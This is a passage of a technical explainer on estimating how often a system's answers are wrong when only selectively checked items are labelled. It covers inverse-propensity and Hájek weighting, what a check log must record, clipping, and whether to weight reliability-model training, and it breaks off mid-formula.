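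### A fixed threshold and a model that runs to its limit

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small example in which a hard cut-off ruins retraining in a single step. The example is about lending, but it applies directly to choosing which items to check.

Suppose every item is wrong, and 10% of them carry a mark ($x = 1$) while 90% do not ($x = -1$). The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which can range from 0 to a limit $B$. Its predicted probability of error is $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The controller checks an item if $\theta x \geq 0$.

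If inspectors checked everything, training would minimize the average log loss, a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened:

$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

This rises with $\theta$ over the whole range, so training would set $\theta = 0$, giving a poor model that predicts 50% for every item.

Suppose the deployed model has $\theta$ slightly above zero. The controller checks only the marked items, and all of them are wrong. On those items the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ grows, so retraining raises $\theta$ to its maximum, $B$. If $B$ is 5, the model predicts a 99.3% chance of error for marked items and 0.7% for unmarked ones, although every unmarked item is also wrong. The next round again checks only marked items, where the predictions look excellent.

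The population stays the same throughout this example. The example proves that retraining on checked items can give an answer that is the full width of the parameter range away from the full-data answer, but it doesn't show that this is common. It also relies on a model too simple to give both marked and unmarked items a high probability of error. Adding a constant term would make that possible, but checks on marked items alone would not determine the model's prediction for unmarked ones.

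A fairness measure can look just as good in such a loop. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers equality of opportunity, which compares how often creditworthy applicants from two groups get loans. A lender who measures only accepted applicants will always find a difference of zero, because everyone in that sample got a loan.

The remedy in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* keeps the hard threshold and changes the training objective. Checked items contribute their ordinary loss. For an unchecked item, the method assumes only that the probability of error lies between two known limits, $l$ and $u$. Write $L_1$ for the loss if the item is wrong, $L_0$ for the loss if it is right, and $\Delta = L_1 - L_0$. The unchecked item then contributes

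$$L_0 + \log\left(e^{l\Delta} + e^{u\Delta}\right).$$

If the true probability of error is $p$, the expected loss is $L_0 + p\Delta$, which is greatest when $p$ is at one of its two limits. The logarithm is smooth and always lies a little above that maximum, so training minimizes an upper bound on the unobserved loss. Even with limits of 0 and 1, which don't restrict $p$, this objective stops the runaway in the counterexample. Retraining then gives $\theta \approx 0.105$ instead of $B$, and the prediction for unmarked items is about 47%.

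The guarantee builds on a 2020 result by Juan Perdomo and colleagues about populations that react to a model, as loan applicants might change their behaviour to get a better score. If the reaction is mild enough and all outcomes are visible, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that is optimal for the population it produces. Worst-case retraining eventually stays within a bounded distance of that stable model, and the bound shrinks with fewer unchecked items and with narrower limits. The paper does not prove that worst-case retraining converges.

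Narrow limits require an assumption about how quickly the outcome probability can change between similar items. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, the method was given this rate of change. After 400 rounds, the limits for rejected applicants were about 0.08 apart on average, and the method came closer to the stable model than any alternative tested. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds instead of one made almost no difference, because the threshold had excluded similar people in each round.

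But the data from accepted applicants can't show the rate of change below the threshold. An estimate from 2,000 applicants accepted at random was 0.287, compared with a true value of 0.15. The distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.363, though the loss barely changed. So the method needs either an expert's bound or a random sample to get useful limits, even though it is designed for a controller that never explores.

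### When varied inputs are enough

A controller that never explores on purpose may still learn to choose well. In the abandoned-group example, each group's estimate came only from its own checks, but a reliability model usually combines information across groups. Suppose the error rate is 6% for short general answers, 11% for long general answers, 11% for short legal answers and 16% for long legal answers, so length and legal content each add five points. The first ten checks of long legal answers have a 17% chance of finding no errors, in which case a controller using separate averages would abandon that group. A model that adds the two effects, fitted to hundreds of checks on the other three groups, would still predict an error rate close to 16%, so the controller would keep checking long legal answers and recover from the misleading start.

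Hamsa Bastani, Mohsen Bayati and Khashayar Khosravi proved a more general result in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*. A contextual bandit is a repeated choice between actions, based on an item's features, where only the chosen action's result is seen. They showed that a greedy rule can learn about as fast as rules that explore deliberately if there are two actions, outcomes follow a linear model and the features vary enough. Because the items vary, each action looks best for some of them, so both actions keep producing data.

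This is a valid objection to the idea that every greedy loop gets stuck, but it applies only partly to checking. An unchecked item produces no outcome, so all the variation has to come from the checked items. It may do so if the controller has a fixed daily budget and the mix of items changes, because inspectors would then check lower-ranked items on quiet days. In the threshold counterexample, the checked items provide no variation because they all have the mark. The model's assumption that one parameter describes both marked and unmarked items also pushes its prediction for unmarked items down to 0.7% in that example.

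## How does a recorded selection probability remove the bias?

In the running example, the controller selects half of the risky items but only one in 20 of the safe ones. Anyone who knows these probabilities can correct the imbalance by counting each checked risky item as two items and each checked safe item as 20. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, counts each checked item as one divided by its selection probability. It requires the right probabilities but not a good model of which items are wrong.

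### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Write $H_i$ for everything the controller knew when it decided about item $i$, including the results of earlier checks. The selection probability is $e_i = P(A_i = 1 \mid H_i)$. Since $A_i$ is either 1 or 0, its expected value given $H_i$ is also $e_i$, so

$$E\left[\frac{A_i}{e_i} \,\middle|\, H_i\right] = \frac{E[A_i \mid H_i]}{e_i} = \frac{e_i}{e_i} = 1.$$

Every item has an average weight of one. For example, a safe item has weight 20 in one draw out of 20 and weight zero in the others.

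The next step brings in the error $Y_i$. The controller decides using only $H_i$ and a random number, and the random number has no connection with whether the item is wrong. Knowing $Y_i$ as well therefore wouldn't change the selection probability, and

$$E\left[\frac{A_i Y_i}{e_i} \,\middle|\, H_i, Y_i\right] = \frac{e_i}{e_i}\,Y_i = Y_i.$$

Adding this up over all $N$ items and dividing by $N$ gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, whose average over the random draws is the population error rate:

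$$\hat\mu_{HT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i Y_i}{e_i}, \qquad E[\hat\mu_{HT}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i = \mu.$$

Unchecked items contribute zero to the sum, so the estimate does not require their outcomes. In the running example, the 300 errors found in risky items count as 300/0.5 = 600, and the 20 found in safe items count as 20/0.05 = 400. The total is 1,000 errors in 10,000 items, or 10%, the correct rate.

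The same weights also correct the reliability model's performance measures. Among the checked items, its sensitivity appeared to be 94% and its specificity 35%. After weighting, 600 of the 1,000 errors are among the risky items, so sensitivity is 60%. The 380 correct items checked in the safe group represent 380/0.05 = 7,600 of the 9,000 correct items, so specificity is 84%.

Survey statisticians call this reasoning design-based. As *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains, it treats everything except the selection as fixed. The estimator is therefore unbiased regardless of how the errors are distributed or how bad the reliability model is. It remains unbiased when the model is retrained, because the probabilities may depend on earlier results, which are part of $H_i$. This is why weighting removed the bias in Nie and colleagues'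 simulations.

The derivation fails if $e_i$ is zero for an item that might be wrong. If the controller never checked safe items, the estimate would be 600 errors, or 6%, and no choice of weights could recover the other 400.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The weights of the checked items add up to $N$ only on average. If the controller happened to select 420 safe items instead of 400, the weights would add up to 1,000/0.5 + 420/0.05 = 10,400. The Horvitz–Thompson estimates of the error rate and of the share of right items would then add up to 104%. The Hájek estimator, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, avoids this by dividing by the actual sum of the weights:

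$$\hat\mu_{H} = \frac{\sum_i A_i Y_i / e_i}{\sum_i A_i / e_i}.$$

With the running example's expected values, this is 1,000/10,000, again 10%. The Hájek estimator doesn't require the population size, and *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2022) describes it as more stable but slightly biased. For independent draws, the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the number of checks, as *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2025) notes.

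But dividing by the sum of the weights can hide a gap in the data. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) warn that this gives wrong answers when the data covers some regions poorly. If the controller never checked safe items, the Hájek estimate would be 600/2,000, or 30%, because it would average over only the risky items. An operator can catch this by comparing the sum of the weights, here 2,000, with the 10,000 items the system handled.

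### When nobody stored the reason for a check

In the warning example, the controller's choices depended on a code checker's warnings, which were not among the reliability model's features. The table compares two estimates from the same checks. One uses the probabilities the controller recorded, and the other uses a single reconstructed probability for all safe-looking items.

| Group | Errors found | Recorded $e$ | Estimated errors | Reconstructed $e$ | Estimated errors |
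|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 300 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.5 | 600 |
| Safe-looking, warning | 105.0 | 0.41 | 256 | 0.05 | 2,099 |
| Safe-looking, no warning | 1.4 | 0.01 | 144 | 0.05 | 29 |
| All | 406.4 | | 1,000 | | 2,728 |

With the recorded probabilities, safe-looking items contribute 256 + 144 = 400 errors, which is correct. If the controller had logged nothing, an engineer would have to reconstruct the probability from the stored features, which show only that an item looked safe. Inspectors checked 400 of the 8,000 safe-looking items, so the engineer would use 0.05 for all of them. This gives 106.4/0.05 = 2,128 errors in safe-looking items, more than five times the true number. The estimated error rate for the whole system is then 27.3%, only slightly better than the unweighted estimate of 29.0%.

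The reconstruction fails because it gives every safe-looking item the same weight, and equal weights can't change the error rate within a group. The estimate of 2,128 errors is therefore still the biased 26.6% applied to 8,000 items. Checking the sum of the weights doesn't reveal the mistake, because 400/0.05 is 8,000, the correct number of safe-looking items. The engineer has the right average probability but doesn't know that the controller gave higher probabilities to the items more likely to be wrong.

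The recorded probabilities work even if the system deleted the warnings long ago. $H_i$ included the warning, but the estimator uses $H_i$ only through $e_i$. One number per item therefore carries the effect of everything the controller used, such as a warning, a score from a model that engineers have since replaced, or the length of the inspectors' queue that afternoon. This is the main argument for logging the probability at the moment of decision. Nobody can reliably recalculate it later without all of those inputs. (What can be done without logged probabilities is the subject of a later section, and the next one asks whether to use the weights in training.)

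### How precise the weighted estimate is

If the controller makes each draw independently, the variance of $A_i$ is $e_i(1-e_i)$. Multiplying $A_i$ by $Y_i/e_i$ multiplies its variance by $Y_i^2/e_i^2$, and $Y_i^2 = Y_i$ because $Y_i$ is 0 or 1. The estimated number of errors therefore has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_i \frac{A_i Y_i}{e_i}\right) = \sum_i Y_i\,\frac{1-e_i}{e_i}.$$

In the running example, each of the 600 errors in risky items adds 0.5/0.5 = 1 to the variance, and each of the 400 errors in safe items adds 0.95/0.05 = 19. The total is 600 + 7,600 = 8,200, and its square root is about 91 errors, so the estimated error rate has a standard error of 0.91 percentage points. The errors in safe items account for 93% of the variance, so extra checks on safe items would improve precision much more than the same number of extra checks on risky ones.

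The formula includes errors that nobody found, but the operator can estimate its value from the checked items by weighting again, as $\sum_i A_i Y_i (1-e_i)/e_i^2$. At the expected values, this estimate is also 8,200, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 11.8%. Checking every item with probability 0.14 would use the same number of checks and give a standard error of 0.78 points. Checking risky items more often therefore makes the overall estimate a little less precise, but it finds 320 errors instead of 140.

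For the Hájek estimator, the approximate variance replaces $Y_i$ with $(Y_i - \mu)^2$, giving a standard error of 0.90 points. Its advantage over the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is tiny here, but it's large when the operator estimates the share of items that are right. The Hájek standard error is still 0.90 points, while the Horvitz–Thompson standard error is 3.8 points because 7,600 right items in the safe group now contribute to its variance. Datta and Polson take from a survey-sampling textbook the rule that the Hájek estimator does better when most outcomes are close to the population mean, and this is an extreme case. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) explains the Hájek estimator and several relatives as ways of cancelling part of the randomness in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

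A common summary of what unequal weights cost is the effective sample size, usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish. With $w_i = 1/e_i$ for each checked item, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of checks. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025) gives the underlying principle that, for a given average weight, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator rises with the spread of the weights. The 1,400 checks in the running example have an effective sample size of about 610. In the warning example it is about 138, because the 72 checks of items without warnings each have a weight of 100. These figures are rough, since the formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights. In the running example, the formula gives too low a figure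 because the items with large weights are rarely wrong.

The estimated standard error can also be badly wrong. In the warning example, the true standard error is 1.23 points, and inspectors find an average of only 1.4 errors among items without warnings. There is a 24% chance that they find none. The estimated rate would then be about 8.6%, with a 95% interval from about 8.0% to 9.2%, which misses the true rate. The interval is too narrow because the variance estimate, like the estimated rate, leaves out the errors that inspectors didn't find.

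Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes this problem at YouTube, which estimates the share of videos that break its rules from a sample weighted towards videos with high classifier scores. In one simulated example, 10,000 reviews were expected to include 6.7 violations from the low-risk group. About a third of the time they included five or fewer, which made the standard error at least 9% too small. Sampling fewer low-scoring videos makes this worse. Liu's team had better results with the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary results to each group before calculating the interval.

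### Clipping

Clipping limits the largest weights so that a few items can't dominate the estimate. In the warning example, lowering the maximum weight from 100 to 50 reduces the standard error from 1.23 points to 0.67. But errors in items without warnings now count as 72 on average instead of 144, which makes the estimate 0.72 points too low. Clipping still helps because the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, falls from 1.23 points to 0.99.

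With 100 times as many items and checks, clipping would raise the typical error from 0.12 points to more than 0.7. Clipping brings back part of the original selection bias because it again undercounts the items that the controller rated safe, and this bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Clipping doesn't always help in small samples either. In the running example, a maximum weight of 10 lowers the standard error from 0.91 to 0.50 points but makes the average estimate 8%, which is two points too low.

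Bottou and colleagues use a stricter version that gives zero weight to any observation whose weight is above the limit, then bounds the resulting bias. They got consistent results with the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the data, although they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing it before seeing the data. In the warning example, setting the weights of 100 to zero removes every item without a warning, which is 72% of the population, and the estimate becomes 8.6%. Anywhere from none to all of the removed items could be wrong, so the true rate could be between 8.6% and 80.6%, before allowing for random error.

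That range is useless as an estimate, but its width helps in deciding how to collect more data. If most of the uncertainty comes from poorly explored regions, Bottou and colleagues recommend changing how the system collects data. If most of it comes from random error, they recommend collecting more data in the same way.

### What the log must hold

An operator who wants to use these methods needs a record of the following:

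- Every item the system handled, including the unchecked ones. These give the population size and show which kinds of items had probabilities near zero.
- The item's features as they stood when the controller decided. A link to a database entry isn't enough if another process can update the entry later.
- The final selection probability, after any budget limit or override.
- The version of the checking policy, including the reliability model behind it.
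- The random draw and whether it selected the item.
- Whether an inspector completed the check, when, and what the result was.

Independent draws don't give a fixed number of checks, which matters when there is a budget. In the running example, the number varies around 1,400 with a standard deviation of about 30. The controller can repeat the whole set of draws until it selects exactly the right number of items, but this changes the selection probabilities. Suppose there are two items, with initial probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and time for one check. The draws select only the first item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and only the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The controller draws again after any other outcome, so the final probabilities are 0.64/0.68 = 0.94 and 0.04/0.68 = 0.06. If the second item is checked, it should have a weight of 17, but an operator who logged the initial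 probability would give it a weight of 5.

Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, describe an existing algorithm that adjusts the initial probabilities so that the final ones match the intended ones. They also prove that in large samples this method has no higher variance than independent draws with the same selection probabilities. By the standard large-sample approximation, the standard error in the running example would fall only slightly, from 0.91 points to about 0.88.

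Overrides, in which inspectors check items that the draw didn't select, cause larger errors. Suppose customers complain about 20 wrong answers that the controller rated safe and didn't select, and inspectors check all 20. If the log marks these items as checked and keeps their original probability of 0.05, each counts as 20 errors, and the estimated error rate rises from 10% to 14%. Recording the draw's result solves this, because the operator can define $A_i$ as "the draw selected this item" and leave the complaint checks out of the weighted sum. Pinterest's records of whether a label came from an escalation or an audit serve a similar purpose.

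Unfinished checks cause the opposite error. If inspectors start with the risky items and complete only 300 of the 400 checks of safe items, they find about 15 errors instead of 20. Dividing by the selection probability of 0.05 then gives an estimate of 300 errors instead of 400. If completion is unrelated to whether a safe item is wrong, the operator can correct this by multiplying 0.05 by the completion rate of 0.75, since 15/0.0375 is 400. But Liu notes that rule-breaking videos may take longer to verify, which would leave a disproportionate share of violations among the unfinished reviews. Reweighting can't correct that, so Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

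### Faulty logs and randomization in production

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system built around this kind of log. The system chooses, for example, the top article on the MSN news homepage, and it records the context, the choice, the resulting reward (usually a click) and the probability of the choice. In a log of checks, the corresponding fields are the item's features, whether the controller selected it, the inspector's result and the selection probability. The system generates each random draw from the event's identifier and stores the identifier of the policy used, so engineers can replay any decision exactly. Agarwal and colleagues say that this helped them diagnose many failures.

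They also measured the damage that logging faults can do. They introduced a fault into a randomly chosen 80% of a day's MSN data, trained a policy on that portion, and compared the policy's estimated performance there with its estimated performance on the remaining, correct data. Without faults, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

| Fault in the training data | Factor by which the estimates differed |
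|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities, from overriding 10% of choices | 3.0 |
| The choice itself used as a feature | 8.7 |
| Browsing history reset in 20% of the data | 1.2 |
| User demographics deleted | 2.4 |
| Clicks on the two top articles recorded too early | 1.3 |

These faults were simulated on one website, so the factors may be quite different for a checking system. Agarwal and colleagues had seen the first four in practice, though. They describe the first as a common error: editors or business rules replace the system's choice, and the log then pairs the replacement with the probability of the original choice. They prevent the last fault by waiting a fixed time for every reward before using any of them, so that quick results aren't used sooner than slow ones.

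*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) provides direct evidence that correctly logged probabilities work in live systems. It uses a search engine's logs to estimate how another policy would perform, then compares those estimates with the results of running that policy over the same period. The weighted estimates were centred on the true values, while an average that ignored the probabilities had much larger errors.

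Bottou and colleagues ran a similar test on advertisements in Microsoft's Bing search engine. They multiplied the minimum scores that ads needed for a prominent position by a random factor, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected data on 22 million result pages over five weeks. They then reweighted these pages to estimate what would have happened with minimum scores about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate slice of traffic where Bing had made that change. Randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but had no statistically significant effect on clicks or revenue.

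Random checks may have a greater downside than random advertising decisions, because inspectors' time is limited. In the running example, inspectors find 20 errors in their 400 checks of safe items, but they would have found about 120 by checking 400 additional risky items instead.

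## Should the reliability model be trained with these weights?

Inverse-propensity weights correct the estimate of how often a system is wrong. Engineers can also apply them to the training loss when they retrain the reliability model. This helps a model that is too simple for its data, but experiments with neural networks are less encouraging.

### The weighted training loss

Write $m_\theta(X)$ for the prediction of a reliability model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one item, such as the squared error. The weighted training loss and its average over the random draws are

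$$\hat L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i}{e_i}\,\ell\big(m_\theta(X_i), Y_i\big), \qquad E[\hat L(\theta)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(m_\theta(X_i), Y_i\big).$$

On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on the whole population because each item's weight averages one, whether or not the item is wrong. Unweighted training minimizes the average loss over the checked items, which is about $E[e\ell]/E[e]$, where $e$ is an item's probability of being checked and $\ell$ is its loss. It therefore favours parameters that fit the items the controller often checks.

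The equality holds for any $\theta$ fixed in advance. Training chooses $\theta$ to fit the checked items, so the loss on those items is usually lower than the loss on new items. This also happens with a random sample, and weights don't prevent it.

In the earlier example, short, medium and long answers had true error rates of 20%, 5% and 20%, but a straight line fitted to the checked items predicted 0%, 9% and 18%. Weighting gives each length the same total weight, so the fitted line is flat at 15%, as it would be with a random sample.

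Over the population, the weighted line has a root-mean-square error of 7.1 percentage points and the unweighted line has one of 11.8. Over the checked items, the unweighted line has the smaller error, at 5.3 points compared with 7.8. An engineer who compared the two lines on the checked items without weights would therefore choose the wrong one.

Weights only change which mistakes a simple model makes. The weighted line predicts a 15% error rate for every answer, so it doesn't help decide what to check. The unweighted line at least sends inspectors to long answers, 20% of which are wrong, but it also leads the controller to stop checking short ones.

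A model with a separate error rate for each length doesn't need the weights. All short answers have the same weight, so weighting doesn't change their average error rate. But even a model this flexible can need weights if the controller selects items using information the model lacks. In the warning example, the model retrained without weights estimates a 26.6% error rate for safe-looking items. With weights from the logged probabilities, it learns the correct rate of 5% from the same checks.

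### Weighted learning from a stream

The standard theory of weighted training on self-chosen labels comes from active learning. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, wanted to fix a flaw in earlier algorithms, some of which could fail to find the best available model even with unlimited labels. Their algorithm works on a stream:

1. An item arrives, and the algorithm computes a probability $p_t$ from the item and all earlier results.
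2. It requests the label with probability $p_t$.
3. If it gets the label, it stores the item with weight $1/p_t$.
4. It picks the model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored items.

They proved that if $p_t$ never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the weighted loss of every candidate model approaches its population loss, so the algorithm ends up with the best candidate. The proof doesn't require any candidate to fit the data perfectly. The algorithm needs up to $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, which is 800 times as many when $p_{\min}$ is 0.05, so the bound is reassuring only in the long run.

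*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states that the weighted error is unbiased for any rule that keeps the probabilities above zero. This covers a controller that checks items because they are probably wrong, although an active learner would choose different items. Beygelzimer and colleagues' main rule keeps a set of candidate models still close to the best, and sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss that any two of them could have on the item. Suppose two candidates predict error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, with squared error as the loss. If the item turns out to be wrong, their losses are 0.81 and 0.49, so $p_t$ is 0.32. If every candidate predicts 0.9, $p_t$ is zero because the label can't distinguish between them, but a controller meant to catch errors would check that item first.

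A zero probability of checking an item is harmless here only because the algorithm compares candidates, and an item on which they all have the same loss doesn't affect the comparison. That item still affects an estimate of the error rate, so logs collected by such a rule could be good for training but useless for measuring how often the system is wrong.

In their first experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Active learning performed about as well as training on all 2,000 labels and requested fewer than a third of them. They also tried a simpler rule based on disagreement among ten decision trees, with a minimum probability of 0.1, on five standard datasets:

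| Dataset | Share of labels requested | Error rate, weighted active learning | Error rate, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Pima | 67.6% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| Spambase | 44.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Yeast | 82.2% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

Selective labelling used fewer labels with little loss of accuracy. But these results compare training on selected labels with training on all labels, so they can't show that the weights helped. That would require comparing weighted and unweighted training on the same selected labels.

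*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new bounds on how well models trained under this scheme do on unseen data. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) discusses the possibility that weighted labels chosen for one model might be better for training a different one later. This would matter to an operator who expects to replace the reliability model but keep the old checks.

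### Drawing from a fixed pool

In a stream, each item gets its own random draw. Suppose instead that the controller collects a day's items in a pool and draws them one at a time, updating its probabilities after each result and never drawing the same item twice. Let $q$ be the probability that it draws a particular item at a particular step. Giving the item the weight $1/(Nq)$ is wrong, even if the controller chooses completely at random.

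With ten items and equal probabilities, the first draw has $q = 1/10$ and a weight of 1. The second has $q = 1/9$ and a weight of 0.9, and the tenth has a weight of 0.1. The ten weights average 0.55, so the estimated loss would be 45% too low on average, even after inspectors had checked every item. This happens because each draw represents only the items left in the pool, and the weights don't account for the items already taken out.

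Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, solved this in two steps. Their first estimator adds the known losses of the earlier items to each new term. That removes the bias but treats early and late draws unequally. With ten items, two draws and equal probabilities, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9. Their second estimator, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), averages the weighted losses of the $M$ drawn items, where the $m$-th item has weight

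$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right).$$

If the probabilities are equal, every weight is 1, and the same is true once inspectors have checked the whole pool. For an unequal case, take $N = 10$ and $M = 2$, with $q = 0.5$ for the first item drawn and $q = 0.05$ for the second:

$$v_1 = 1 + \tfrac{8}{9}\left(\tfrac{1}{10 \times 0.5} - 1\right) = 0.29, \qquad v_2 = 1 + \tfrac{8}{8}\left(\tfrac{1}{9 \times 0.05} - 1\right) = 2.22.$$

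Compared with a draw under equal probabilities, the first item was five times as likely to be drawn, so its loss counts for less, and the second was less than half as likely, so its loss counts for more.

LURE needs the pool size, the order of the draws and the value of $q$ at each step. The alternative is to calculate each item's overall chance of selection by averaging over every order of draws and every result that could have changed the later probabilities. A controller that makes independent draws and logs $e$ can keep using $1/e$. Like $1/e$ weights, LURE leaves out the losses of items that had no chance of selection.

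### When weighting made the network worse

Farquhar and colleagues first tested LURE on models that stayed fixed while the loss was estimated. One was a straight line, evaluated on 101 points from a curved relationship. The selection rule favoured points far from those already chosen. The other was a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of single values. It had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They made the task harder by randomizing 10% of the training labels and including 100 times as many zeros as nines. Here the selection rule favoured images for which plausible parameter values gave different predictions.

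In both tests, the unweighted loss was too high because the rules picked unusual or difficult cases. LURE removed this bias. The weighted estimates varied a lot from run to run for the straight line, but no more than the unweighted ones for the network on MNIST.

They then trained separate networks with and without the weights after every three new labels, using the same labelled images for both so that selection couldn't explain any difference between them. For linear regression, weighting lowered the loss on the population and, with only a few points, came close to the best possible line. For the neural network, weighting made the test loss slightly but significantly worse and reduced accuracy a little more. Results were similar on images of clothing and on a version of MNIST with balanced classes. With Monte Carlo dropout, another approximate Bayesian method, weighting made little difference.

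Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel out. Selection makes the unweighted training loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low because a flexible model fits its training data better than new data. They measured overfitting bias separately by subtracting the trained model's LURE loss on its training data from its loss on the population. For linear regression, overfitting bias was much smaller than selection bias, so removing selection bias helped. For the MNIST network the two were about the same size and had opposite signs, and for the clothing images overfitting bias was larger. On this account, training on difficult cases accidentally acts as regularization, meaning that it limits overfitting.

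Selective checking can bias the loss in the same direction. In the running example, a reliability model with correct probabilities has an average log loss of 0.61 on risky items and 0.20 on safe ones, because an outcome with a 30% chance is harder to predict than one with a 5% chance. Its average loss is 0.49 on the checked items and 0.28 on the population. If nearly all the risky items were wrong, they would be easy to predict, and the bias could go the other way.

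In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with a network that treats its depth as uncertain and initially favours shallow, simple versions. They expected it to overfit less and therefore to benefit from the weights. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, it overfitted less than a dropout network, but training with LURE made almost no difference to its test performance.

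This is evidence against the cancellation account only if selection bias was larger than overfitting bias in these networks, and the paper is inconsistent about that. According to its introduction, selection bias was larger, but according to its results, overfitting bias was larger on the three datasets shown. Murray and colleagues' own explanation is that weights reduce bias but make the trained model depend more on a few heavily weighted items, which adds variance that offsets the benefit. They argue that overfitting is part of this variance, which adds to the error and can't cancel a bias. A straight line would benefit from weights because a few points are enough to determine it, so the variance hardly rises.

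Farquhar and colleagues found that LURE often varied less than the unweighted loss, but they measured the variance of the estimated loss for a fixed model. Murray and colleagues' argument is about how much the trained model varies, so the two don't necessarily conflict. The two experiments don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a flexible model with few checks has little to gain from weighted training.

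### Why weights fade in long training

With enough training, weights may stop affecting a neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weights. Networks trained with different weights gave the same label to 82% of test images on average, and networks with the same weights but different random starts did so for 78%.

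For example, suppose a model is trained on two items, a wrong one at $x = 1$ with weight 20 and a right one at $x = -1$ with weight 1. The model scores each item as $ax + b$ and classifies it as wrong when the score is positive. Any large enough slope $a$ classifies both items correctly, but a larger slope always reduces the log loss, so training keeps increasing it. When the slope is large, the best intercept is about $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 20 \approx 1.5$. The boundary is at $-b/a$, which is $-0.15$ for a slope of 10 and $-0.015$ for a slope of 100. The weights shift the intercept by a fixed amount while the slope keeps growing, so the boundary approaches the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

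The same thing can happen whenever a network can classify all its training data correctly. The weights affect how the network trades one item's loss against another's, and it no longer has to make that trade. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Label noise doesn't necessarily prevent it. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, the weights still made little difference, because the network memorized the flipped labels too. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect by keeping the slope from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't penalize large parameters and didn't preserve the effect.

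These experiments weighted whole classes and measured which class the network chose. A reliability model has to produce probabilities instead. If it is trained until it separates every wrong item from every right one, it gives the training items probabilities close to 1 or 0, which are not useful predictions for a kind of item that is wrong 5% of the time. An engineer should therefore already have a reason to stop training earlier or add a penalty, and the weights may then still matter. But in the warning example, weights corrected the rate by averaging over items that looked the same to the model. A network that reads the full text of each answer could memorize every checked item separately and lose that correction.

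Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class clearly shifted the networks' predictions, and that this effect lasted while the effect of weighting the loss did not. Beygelzimer and colleagues used a similar method in their decision-tree experiments, randomly discarding items so that the rest no longer needed weights. In the running example, engineers could keep all 400 checked safe items and a random tenth of the 1,000 risky ones. This would match the population's ratio of four to one, but it would discard 900 of the 1,400 checks.

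### Newer and larger models

All of these networks are small by 2026 standards. Farquhar and colleagues argued that this strengthens their result, since a larger network should overfit more and gain less from weights. That is plausible for a network trained from scratch on a few labels, but less clear for a large pretrained model that engineers adapt with a short round of training. Byrd and Lipton saw signs of this difference when they tested BERT, a language model from 2018. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Engineers usually adapted BERT in three or four passes, and at that point the weights were still affecting its predictions.

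Engineers can also freeze a large model and retrain only its last layer, which is a linear model on top of features that the rest of the network computes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case when the layer can't separate the training data perfectly. Weighting still works there, but the usual weights are too small. They wanted equal error rates for a common and a rare class. With $\pi_+$ as the rare class's share of the data and $\delta$ as the number of features divided by the number of training examples, the best relative weight for the rare class under squared loss is

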